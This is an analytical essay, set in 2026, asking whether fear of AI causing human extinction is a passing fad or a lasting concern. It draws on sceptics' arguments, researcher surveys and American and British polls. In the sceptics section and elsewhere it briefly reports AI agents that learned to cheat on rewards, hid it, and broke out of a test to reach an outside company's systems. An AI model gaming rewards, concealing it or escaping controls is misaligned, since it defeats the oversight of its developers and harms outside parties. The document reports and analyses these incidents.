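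The states had fewer obstacles. The elections gave the Democrats six more governorships, bringing their total to 30, and made Congress much less likely to override state AI laws. The National Law Review therefore expected the laws of California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois to remain the baseline for companies. Much of this legislation does not concern extinction. For example, the California and Colorado rules due to take effect on 1 January 2027 cover automated decision-making. Governor Newsom of California, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years before, also issued executive orders on AI. According to *Democrats prepare an artificial intelligence plan*, a Bulgarian report published by Fakti.bg on 5 December, an expert commission he convened was proposing standards for safety tests, independent oversight and mandatory incident reports.

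### Wang's warning in November

Hinton took his own warning to Congress and said it had "maybe a year" left to act, the left-wing news site Common Dreams reported. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would greatly affect the future. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, was the best-known opponent of such fears.

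Wang was reacting to a mathematical result announced two days earlier. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had worked with the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Common Dreams called the claim unverified. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reported that the proof had passed several important computer checks and that, according to Scientific American, independent mathematicians considered it almost certainly valid.

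Wang argues that AI will soon do its own research and improve itself, because it can now help to solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, and AI research is intellectually much easier than that. Wang thinks people would find it hard to keep control of unlimited self-improvement, or of a machine a thousand times more capable than they are.

The argument is weakest where it moves from mathematics to AI research. A computer can check a proof step by step, but an AI researcher must run experiments that take time, need expensive hardware and often give ambiguous results. Wang partly allowed for this by listing experimentation and practical know-how among the things that AI still lacked. He thought that lack of intelligence was no longer what held it back. If he was right, self-improvement could still be slow because, as Hanson argued, many small practical obstacles would take time to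 remove.

Wang asked the industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its default path and attacked the idea that superintelligence is inevitable, but he did not call for a ban or promise that Meta would slow down. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang had not suggested that governments should stop the companies. Wang answered critics the next day in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduced. He admitted that the heads of other laboratories had already said much of what he said, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months for safety reasons.

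Two politicians used Wang's warning to demand much more. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote that action "can't wait until 2027" and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. She had already made the same demands the day after the election. Sanders repeated his call for a pause and a ban, and added a demand for a national moratorium on data centres. The day before Wang's post, protesters in London had held a March Against AI Extinction.

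The timing of the post also counts against the suspicion that talk of extinction is only marketing. Technology shares had fallen sharply on 5 November, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI down. Seventeen days later, a senior executive of a listed company gave that Congress another reason to do so.

By early December members of Congress were circulating draft bills, some with sponsors from both parties, but had not agreed on which ideas to adopt or on whether federal rules should replace state laws. Sanders told the Senate that AI development should count as a national emergency. A new group called Irreplaceable started a campaign of at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, predicted that the opposition to regulation would "break dramatically", an outcome he was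 campaigning for, as Hagemann was for the one he forecast in 2017.

### What the sceptics argued in 2026

LeCun, who had left his post at Meta, still thought that people overstated the risk of an AI takeover. TVW quoted him saying that the biggest danger was "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will filter most of the information people receive. People who share his view worry that safety rules will favour large companies over small ones. This concern is a serious objection to particular laws, such as those requiring expensive licences, but it is no reason to think that a very capable machine would be easy to control.

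The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had set out a fuller alternative in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" did not mean unimportant. They distinguished between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products, and argued that adoption takes decades because organisations have to change how they work. They also distinguished intelligence from power, arguing that a clever system can do little harm unless people give it access and authority, and they expected much of human work to consist of supervising AI. They therefore recommended making society more resilient rather than keeping the technology in a few hands.

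Slow adoption is a good reason to expect employment to change gradually, but it offers less protection against the failures of 2026, which happened inside the laboratories before customers had adopted anything. Recursive self-improvement, if it is possible, would also happen there first. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against extinction therefore depends more on whether developers can keep capable systems under supervision than on how quickly other businesses buy them.

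*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay in Breakthrough Journal, takes its title from slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Its two writers claimed no special knowledge of AI. They had spent much of their careers studying predictions of environmental catastrophe, and had learned that new risks usually look much like old ones. They were more worried about criminals and governments using AI than about AI acting against people's wishes.

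Their best argument is about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Training had rewarded cheating that nobody detected, so the agents learned to cheat and hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a badly secured test environment, and deliberately switched off its usual safeguards. The two writers saw no sign that the agents had acted of their own volition, and no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in products on sale. They compared such tests to flights in which pilots push a prototype aircraft until something fails.

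This explanation is plausible, but it does not contradict Bostrom as much as they suggest. His argument starts from engineers who reward the wrong thing and get a system that pursues it competently, and it does not require volition or consciousness. The Breakthrough essay describes the attack in the same way. The comparison with test flights is also limited, because test pilots try not to crash into other people's property, and these agents reached an outside company's computers.

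The essay also calls misalignment incoherent, because critics apply the word both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that breaks instructions to solve a problem. The complaint about loose usage is fair, since the two cases have different causes and need different remedies, but both can happen. The two writers then discussed a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which had ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, although hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. The writers concluded that extinction was the wrong standard for AI safety, since such a war would be unthinkable even if it didn't cause extinction. Someone who accepts this would still want many of the safeguards that Cantwell proposed.

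The science writer Philip Ball argued in October that the AI industry had imposed the story of extinction on the public. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an article in the British magazine Prospect, he wrote that the industry could do this because people had grown up with tales of intelligent machines and because politicians and journalists have little practice in questioning technologists. He complained that reporters assumed the people who make AI must know best.

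Ball is right that skill at training models does not make someone an expert on the future of humanity. But the industry did not invent the story. Good published his argument in 1965, and Ball himself cites Bostrom's 2014 book, which appeared before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. People who were already worried about AI helped to found and finance some of these companies. This is a reason to discount their employees' testimony a little, since companies that attract worried people will have worried employees whatever their models do.

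In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), the journalist Carl Franzen gave two reasons for calm. He believed that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value human existence. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis denies this, and Franzen had no evidence from such a machine because none exists. He also expected people to have comparably powerful AI systems on their side, which would help only if those systems were reliably under control. Like the Breakthrough writers, he was more afraid of people using AI to harm others, and he still favoured international cooperation on AI safety. Common Dreams quoted the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who denied that superintelligence was coming and saw "technofascists" as the danger.

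None of these arguments includes a forecast that the worry will fade. Of the four claims from 2015, the sceptics of 2026 made the one that the fear was mistaken. They also argued that the fear served the companies, a charge that was rare in 2015. Ball found it strange that warnings which were "nothing new" had such an impact, and the Breakthrough writers complained of a "recursive debate". Both complaints are about a subject that keeps coming back. If Ball's explanation is correct, the worry should last as long as it is useful to a very rich industry, which is nearly the opposite of the fad forecast.

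### The alarm of 2026 compared with that of 2014 and 2015

| | 2014 and 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known speakers | Hawking, Musk, Gates, Bostrom | Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei, Hinton, Wang |
| Their work | Mostly outside AI | Mostly building or studying AI |
| Evidence | Good's argument, thought experiments, surveys of researchers | The same argument, agents that reached outside systems, faster automation of AI research, a probable proof of the Riemann Hypothesis |
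| Time given | Decades, or no date | Ten years or less, and one year to act |
| Main demands | Safety research; international rules (Musk) | Slower development, audits and incident reports; for some, a pause or a ban |
| First results | About $7 million in grants | A voluntary accord, a dialogue with China, draft laws |

In 2015 a sceptic could point out that the famous people who were worried did not work on AI, and that many people who worked in the field were calm. By 2026 the people who build the systems were among the most frightened, and sceptics had to explain why. They could cite self-interest, or argue that Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI. Neither explanation fits Hinton well, since he had left the industry.

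The evidence for extinction warnings had improved since 2014, but less than the standing of the people giving them. In 2026 there were real cases of capable systems pursuing badly chosen goals against their makers' wishes and outside the limits they had set, which nobody could point to in 2014. These cases show that companies can lose control of agents for a time, but people stopped them, and Hubinger still rated the risk from existing models as low. The conclusion that AI will kill everyone still depends on the 2014 argument that systems will become much more capable than people and that the failures will grow with them. Ng's reply that worrying about AI safety was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars had become hard to defend, because some failures of control had already happened. How serious such failures would become was still disputed.

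The demands changed most. The 2015 letter called for research, which costs an AI company almost nothing. A pause or a ban would cost the largest companies much of their expected profit. Anyone calling for one has to persuade people who would lose by it, so the new warnings had powerful opponents from the first week.

Unlike Hawking and Gates, the speakers of 2026 also took the risk of giving dates. Amodei's period for a swarm that could take over the internet ends in September 2027, and Coxon's decade ends in 2030. Neither man said a disaster was certain by those dates, so an uneventful 2027 would not strictly refute them, but most people will not read the warnings so carefully. If nothing terrible has happened by then, Hanson's crying-wolf effect could be stronger than in 2023, when no deadlines had expired.

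## What measures of attention, opinion and money show, and why the worry lasted

Speeches, draft bills and resignations show that powerful people were arguing about extinction in 2026, but they are poor evidence of how many other people worried about it, or of how the worry changed between the famous moments. Polls and counts are better evidence, but few go back to 2014. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* calls long-run, comparable opinion data on AI rare. Among the few exceptions it lists are two recurring surveys by the polling firm YouGov, one about jobs and the other about whether robots will surpass human intelligence. Tracking the fear of extinction therefore requires combining shorter series with different questions.

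### Newspapers, research papers and money

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who helped organise the Puerto Rico conference, analysed thirty years of New York Times articles up to mid-2016. They found that discussion of AI increased sharply from 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worry about losing control of AI grew in the later years. Their data include the first alarm but end before the quiet years that followed, so they can't be used to test the forecast that the worry would pass.

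Google Trends covers the whole period, but it sets the busiest moment in any chosen period to 100 and scales everything else relative to it. A burst as large as the one in September 2026 would make the peaks of 2015 and 2023 look small, whatever their real size.

Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that the yearly number of articles on AI safety grew by 315 per cent between 2017 and 2022, mostly while public attention was low. Safety still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research, and the count includes work on making ordinary systems reliable, which people would do even if nobody feared extinction. The number of staff at AI safety organisations is a narrower measure. Stephen McAleese estimated that there were about 400 in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025.

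Yearly funding totals would be misleading, because a five-year grant usually counts in full in the year it is awarded, and companies rarely publish what they spend on safety. As a rough comparison, Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI in 2017, when newspapers were losing interest, was several times larger than the total awarded in the 2015 competition. The British institute's yearly budget during the backlash of 2025 was larger still. Public attention fell twice over this period, but funding did not return to its earlier level either time.

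### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts, Grace's forecasting project, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked them to assume that such machines will exist and divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

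| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Year by which such machines have an even chance of existing | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

The first two surveys covered two conferences and the third covered six publication venues, so the groups differ a little. More than four out of five people did not reply, and those who did may have been more worried or less worried than the rest.

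Researchers' estimates of when human-level AI would arrive hardly changed in the six years to the summer of 2022, then became 13 years earlier by the autumn of 2023. Their median estimate of the danger did not change at all, whereas Hinton became more frightened because he had come to expect the technology sooner. Researchers' support for safety research rose by 20 percentage points during the six quiet years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their concern was a fad.

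In 2022 AI Impacts added more direct questions. In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was a 10 per cent chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. That is twice the median answer to the broader question, although losing control is only one of the ways things could turn out extremely badly. The difference is probably partly because AI Impacts gave each question to only some of the respondents, so different people answered the two, and partly because the more direct wording made the danger easier to imagine.

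In 2026 Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median view in the surveys was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". He did not say which survey or question he meant, and AI Impacts had published another survey that September. His figure matches the earlier answers about losing control, while the figure for the broader question in the same surveys was 5 per cent.

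### The American polls since 2023

In early April 2023, soon after the pause letter, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-six per cent were very or somewhat concerned. They had all just answered a question about a pause that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened them. YouGov therefore ran a second poll within days. It moved the pause question later, allowed people to say that AI could not possibly end humanity, and added eight other possible causes of extinction. YouGov again reported 46 per cent.

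The share of people who gave one of the top two answers then fell. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reported 43 per cent in November 2023 (18 and 25 per cent for the two answers), and MarketingProfs reported 36 per cent a year later. The share had hardly changed when YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,132 citizens in March 2025. It returned to 43 per cent by June (YouGov, 2025) and reached 45 per cent the following spring (YouGov, 2026).

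| Dates | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 citizens | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 citizens | 45% |

The smaller polls have margins of error of about 3 to 4 points, so the fall to 36 per cent and the recovery to 45 are probably real, but the differences between 43, 45 and 46 are too small to mean much.

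For about a year and a half, this series moved as Grady and Castro had expected. Hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots, and fear of extinction fell by ten points. The fear then rose again, although AI tools were more familiar than ever, and by April 2026, five months before Coxon resigned, it had almost returned to its 2023 level.

Other answers suggest that familiarity with AI does not simply reduce worry. In April 2023, 63 per cent of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about extinction, against 37 per cent of people who never used them. Frequent users may have been younger, and young people worried more in general. People can also like a product and still fear what it will lead to. In June 2025, 51 per cent of weekly users expected AI to be good for society, about twice the share among all Americans.

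The recovery also followed a wider rise in pessimism about AI. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025, and was 46 per cent in April 2026. Some people who say they fear extinction may just be expressing dislike of AI.

Saying one is "concerned" about extinction is weak evidence of expecting it. In the second poll of April 2023, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. AI ranked fifth of nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 per cent each), a pandemic and climate change. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a forum discussion, complained that YouGov's question doesn't make clear whether people should consider how probable extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could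 reasonably tick "somewhat concerned", because the loss would be total. When Rethink Priorities (2024) asked Americans for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1 per cent, although the median was about 15 per cent.

### The polls of September 2026

The most quoted figure of 2026 came from a poll by Public First, a London research firm, for the news site Politico. It questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, the three days after Amodei published his essay, and Politico published the results on the 16th. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, for a total of 63 per cent. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none.

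The figures changed as other outlets repeated them. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu, described about two-thirds of respondents as warning of "moderate risk", although more than half of them had chosen a higher level. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* put the moderate group at a third, which would make the total 70 per cent. The word "terrified" in Landymore's headline overstates the answers, since the largest of the three groups saw only a moderate risk.

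Other pollsters had asked different questions that year:

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April | 1,099 citizens | Concern that AI will end the human race | 45% concerned |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Public First, for Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
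| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

Worry probably rose in September, but nobody can say by how much. The YouGov and Quinnipiac results, six months apart, differ by 28 points, but the questions were worded differently, and it is much easier to be concerned about something that "could potentially threaten" survival than about something that "will" end it. British polls show how large such effects can be. In June 2023, 17 per cent of Britons put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. In December 2025, 75 per cent told YouGov they were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity.

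In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous agents doing so, while 33 per cent were more concerned about the agents. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

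Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, however, reported that when voters described their feelings about AI in their own words, the share who called it dangerous or said they were afraid of it fell from 16 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2026. Only 1 per cent mentioned fears from science fiction. People can agree with a pollster that AI threatens humanity without thinking of it unprompted. Fox also published its result before the September alarm.

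### The rising-floor test

The low points in attention, when nothing dramatic is happening, can distinguish an issue that lasts from a fad that keeps coming back. After a fad, attention returns to its old level, but if the issue lasts, each low should be higher than the one before it. Peaks can't distinguish the two, because both produce bursts of attention.

The most suitable series is in YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), which tracks two questions the firm has repeatedly asked Britons since 2016. In the first, people choose from a list up to three causes of human extinction that they think are most likely. In the second, they say whether the government should make realistic contingency plans for each threat.

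| | 2016 | January 2022 | Late February 2022 | 31 May–1 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "robots / artificial intelligence" | 5% | 7% | 7% | 17% |
| Want government plans for that threat | 27% | 43% | 44% | 64% |

YouGov (2022) surveyed 1,747 adults in January 2022, and Field reports a sample of 2,076 for 2023 in *Likelihood of various human extinction events and the need for government contingency*. The list of causes changed slightly. It included zombies in 2016 and 2023 but not in January 2022, which is very unlikely to have affected AI's share.

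The readings of 2016 and early 2022 both come from periods without a great alarm, so they are the lows to compare. A difference between two polls has to exceed its own margin of error, which for simple random samples is about

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the sample sizes. Suppose that the 2016 sample was as large as that of January 2022. For 5 and 7 per cent, the margin is then about 1.6 points. Weighting the answers to match the population makes the true margin larger. For its American poll of April 2026, YouGov's own figure of 3.8 points is about 1.3 times what the simple formula gives, and the same factor here would turn 1.6 points into 2. The rise from 5 to 7 per cent is right on that line, and rounding alone could account for up to a point of it. On this question, the floor was level or very slightly higher.

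On the other question, support for planning against a disaster caused by AI clearly rose, from 27 to 43 per cent, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Part of this rise may have come from the pandemic, which could have made people keener on planning for any disaster. But YouGov reported that support for planning against nuclear war rose by only three points over the same period, and support for planning against climate change by six, although both had less room to rise because they were already above 70 per cent. Subtracting six points for the general mood still leaves a gain of ten for AI, in years when newspapers had mostly stopped writing about extinction.

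This is evidence for a rising floor, but YouGov began the series in 2016, after the first alarm, so it can't show the level of worry in early 2014. People could also count 2016 to 2022 as a single long lull, in which Musk's warnings of 2017 and 2018 caused a small rise in worry that the poll missed. Even then, if the worry was a fad, the share should have drifted down over those years, and it didn't on either question.

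A proper third low would have to come after the peak of 2023. Field's *Likelihood of various human extinction events* reports that YouGov repeated the British question about causes on 20 and 21 January 2025 with 2,225 adults, a few weeks after fear in America had reached its lowest measured level. London CND's *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction* reported that about two thirds chose nuclear war. The test needs AI's share in that poll, and without it the British comparison ends in 2023. The American series has had only one low since it began, the 36 per cent of December 2024, so there is no earlier low to compare it with. Monmouth University's 44 per cent in 2015 can't be used to show that the low has fallen, because that poll came soon after the open letter, at a peak, and asked how worried people were about a possible threat to humanity's existence.

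Many Britons moved AI up their list of possible disasters in 2023, and AI's share in the British polls more than doubled. But people were no more likely than before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime. Between 9 and 11 per cent thought one likely in each year.

### Whether people stopped listening

Worry rose from 44 per cent in 2015 to 55 per cent in early 2023 in Monmouth's polls, and from 5 per cent in 2016 to 17 per cent in 2023 in YouGov's British polls. In April 2026 the American figure was back within a point of its level three years earlier, although nothing like the extinction that the 2023 signatories had warned of had happened. Hanson had feared in 2019 that early alarm would lead the public to ignore later warnings. In that case, worry should have been weaker in 2023 than after the first alarm, and weaker again in 2026.

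The low of December 2024 is the best evidence on Hanson's side. Twenty months had passed since the pause letter without a catastrophe, and we would expect such a fall if people had begun to discount the warnings. But they may just as easily have been thinking about something else, such as the presidential election. Either way, they still paid attention to what came next.

Older people have lived through more false alarms, so the effect might also appear as a difference between age groups. In April 2023, 60 per cent of Americans under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 or over. This gap is only weak evidence for Hanson's forecast, because it was about as wide for climate change, asteroids and alien invasion, and nobody had spent the previous decade raising false alarms about aliens. Older people seem to worry less about most possible causes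 of extinction, except nuclear weapons and world war.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. But in the Politico poll, about half thought these leaders sincerely believed that AI might destroy humanity, and only 26 per cent thought their warnings were a marketing stunt. Many people evidently believed warnings from leaders they would not trust with the technology. Low trust is therefore poor evidence of the effect Hanson described, because it can come from fear of AI as easily as from weariness with the warnings.

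Hanson also cared about whether people would act when the time came, and the polls are less reassuring about that. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that 27 per cent of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely, while 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. Someone who really expected human extinction from AI would presumably rank AI among their top issues. Either most of these voters did not mean "likely" very seriously, or they thought extinction was too distant or too far beyond their control to vote on.

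That poll came before the September alarm. Afterwards, large majorities supported moderate action. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summed up its own poll as showing a wish to slow AI down but not stop it. Support for a pause was 48 per cent in the Politico poll, compared with 57 to 61 per cent in April 2023. The drop may reflect different question wording rather than fatigue. In 2023 YouGov asked about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", whereas Public First's question for Politico mentioned no time limit and offered the benefits of continuing as the alternative.

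Hanson's forecast therefore failed for belief, at least until the end of 2026, and remains open for action.

### Four explanations and their timing

Writers on both sides have offered four explanations for why the worry lasted. Each implies rises and falls at different times, so the explanations can be compared with the series above.

| Explanation | When worry should rise | When it should fall |
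|---|---|---|
| AI became more capable and produced troubling evidence | After visible advances and failures | When progress stalls |
| Organisations and donors kept the issue alive | With their budgets and campaigns | When donors leave |
| AI companies gained from it | When they want investment or favourable rules | When warnings threaten their profits |
| News media rewarded it | Around famous people and dramatic events | Within weeks, back to the old level |

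The first explanation fits the largest change in the data. Between February 2022 and June 2023, Britons became more than twice as likely to name AI as a cause of extinction, and in much the same period researchers brought forward their expected date by 13 years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those dates. Earlier advances had less effect on public opinion. GPT-3 and AlphaFold impressed specialists in 2020, but YouGov found the share of Britons naming AI effectively unchanged in early 2022, so the public seems to have responded to what it could try for itself. The explanation fits 2024 badly, because American worry fell that year while models continued to improve.

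Troubling evidence may affect worry more than advances in capability do. Few people outside the field would have noticed a better score in mathematics, but agents that broke out of a test in July 2026 made the news, and the employees who warned the public in September could cite those incidents. This doesn't explain the American recovery of 2025, which came a year before the incidents.

Organisations and donors explain the quiet years better than the peaks. Their spending grew many times over between 2015 and 2021, while the share of Britons who named AI rose only from 5 to 7 per cent. The field lost one of its largest donors when the FTX charity collapsed in November 2022, yet public worry reached a new high within months. Public worry did not follow spending, and campaigns had more influence on it. YouGov's first American poll came less than two weeks after the pause letter, and its British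 poll of 2023 began the day after the extinction statement, so both measured worry just after campaigners had put it in the headlines. But the best-known campaign of 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September, three months after American concern had recovered.

Still, without these organisations there would have been nobody to write the 2023 statement, and far fewer researchers ready to tell reporters and ministers what might go wrong. ChatGPT might then have set off a panic about homework and jobs, with little attention to extinction, though no data series can show what would have happened.

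The idea that companies kept the worry going for profit fits the timing worst. Hawking, Bostrom and Gates warned about AI before OpenAI existed. OpenAI opposed California's safety bill in 2024, and its president paid for a campaign against state AI laws in 2025. Public fear rose in 2025, though it should have kept falling if people were taking it from the companies. Self-interest may explain why some executives spoke about the risk in 2023 or 2026, when they wanted customers, investors or rules they could accept, but it doesn't explain why people were worried in between.

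News coverage explains the shape of the peaks well. The bursts of early 2015, spring 2023 and September 2026 each began with a famous name, a short, quotable text or a resignation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an "online panic" after millions of people discovered that researchers routinely discussed the odds of extinction. Researchers had done so for years, so the September burst came from the discussion reaching more people. It started on X before newspapers picked it up, so "media" is a wider category than it was in 2015. But editors and social networks reward a story only while it is fresh. If media coverage alone had sustained the worry, support for government planning should have been as low in 2022 as in 2016, but it was 16 points higher.

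Media attention best explains how high the peaks were, and the organisations explain why research and expertise survived the lows. Progress in AI is the most convincing reason why new peaks came, because it gave reporters and campaigners something new each time. Their effects can't be separated more exactly because they overlapped in time. In the spring of 2023, for example, better models, open letters, warnings by executives and heavy coverage all arrived within about ten weeks.

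### Why persistence is not proof

Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, commenting on the Politico poll, warned against treating majority opinion about extinction as a guide to the truth. The people Public First questioned had no special knowledge of how a superintelligence would behave, so their answers are evidence about public opinion.

How much a lasting worry says about a real danger depends on how often worries last when there is no danger. In the language of probability,

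odds after = odds before × P(worry lasts if the danger is real) ÷ P(worry lasts if it is not)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the chance that Bostrom was right at 10 per cent. She thinks the worry had an 80 per cent chance of lasting if he was right and a 60 per cent chance if he was wrong, because editors, donors and companies would keep it going either way. Since the worry lasted, her estimate should rise to about 13 per cent. If it had faded, her estimate should have dropped to about 5 per cent, since people also lose interest in real dangers. Neither outcome comes close to settling whether Bostrom was right. Someone more convinced by the explanations based on media, donors and profit would set the two probabilities closer together, and the worry's persistence would then be weaker evidence that he was right.

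Even if the worry lasted because AI progressed, the evidence about the risk is that progress, not the worry. Someone who has already taken the break-ins of July 2026 into account should not raise her estimate of the risk again because the break-ins alarmed the public.

A fall in attention would have been equally indirect evidence about the risk. In 2016, 26 per cent of Britons named an asteroid as a likely cause of extinction, and in January 2022, 25 per cent did. If that share had dropped to zero, the chance of an impact would have been the same. Worry about AI could likewise have vanished in 2018 because people got bored, a war broke out or a donor went bankrupt, but none of these would have affected whether people can control a machine much more capable than themselves.

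Unlike asteroids, AI is built by companies, and worried people can change what those companies build. If their warnings lead to better safeguards and no disaster follows, later critics could still list the episode as a false alarm, even if the danger was real.
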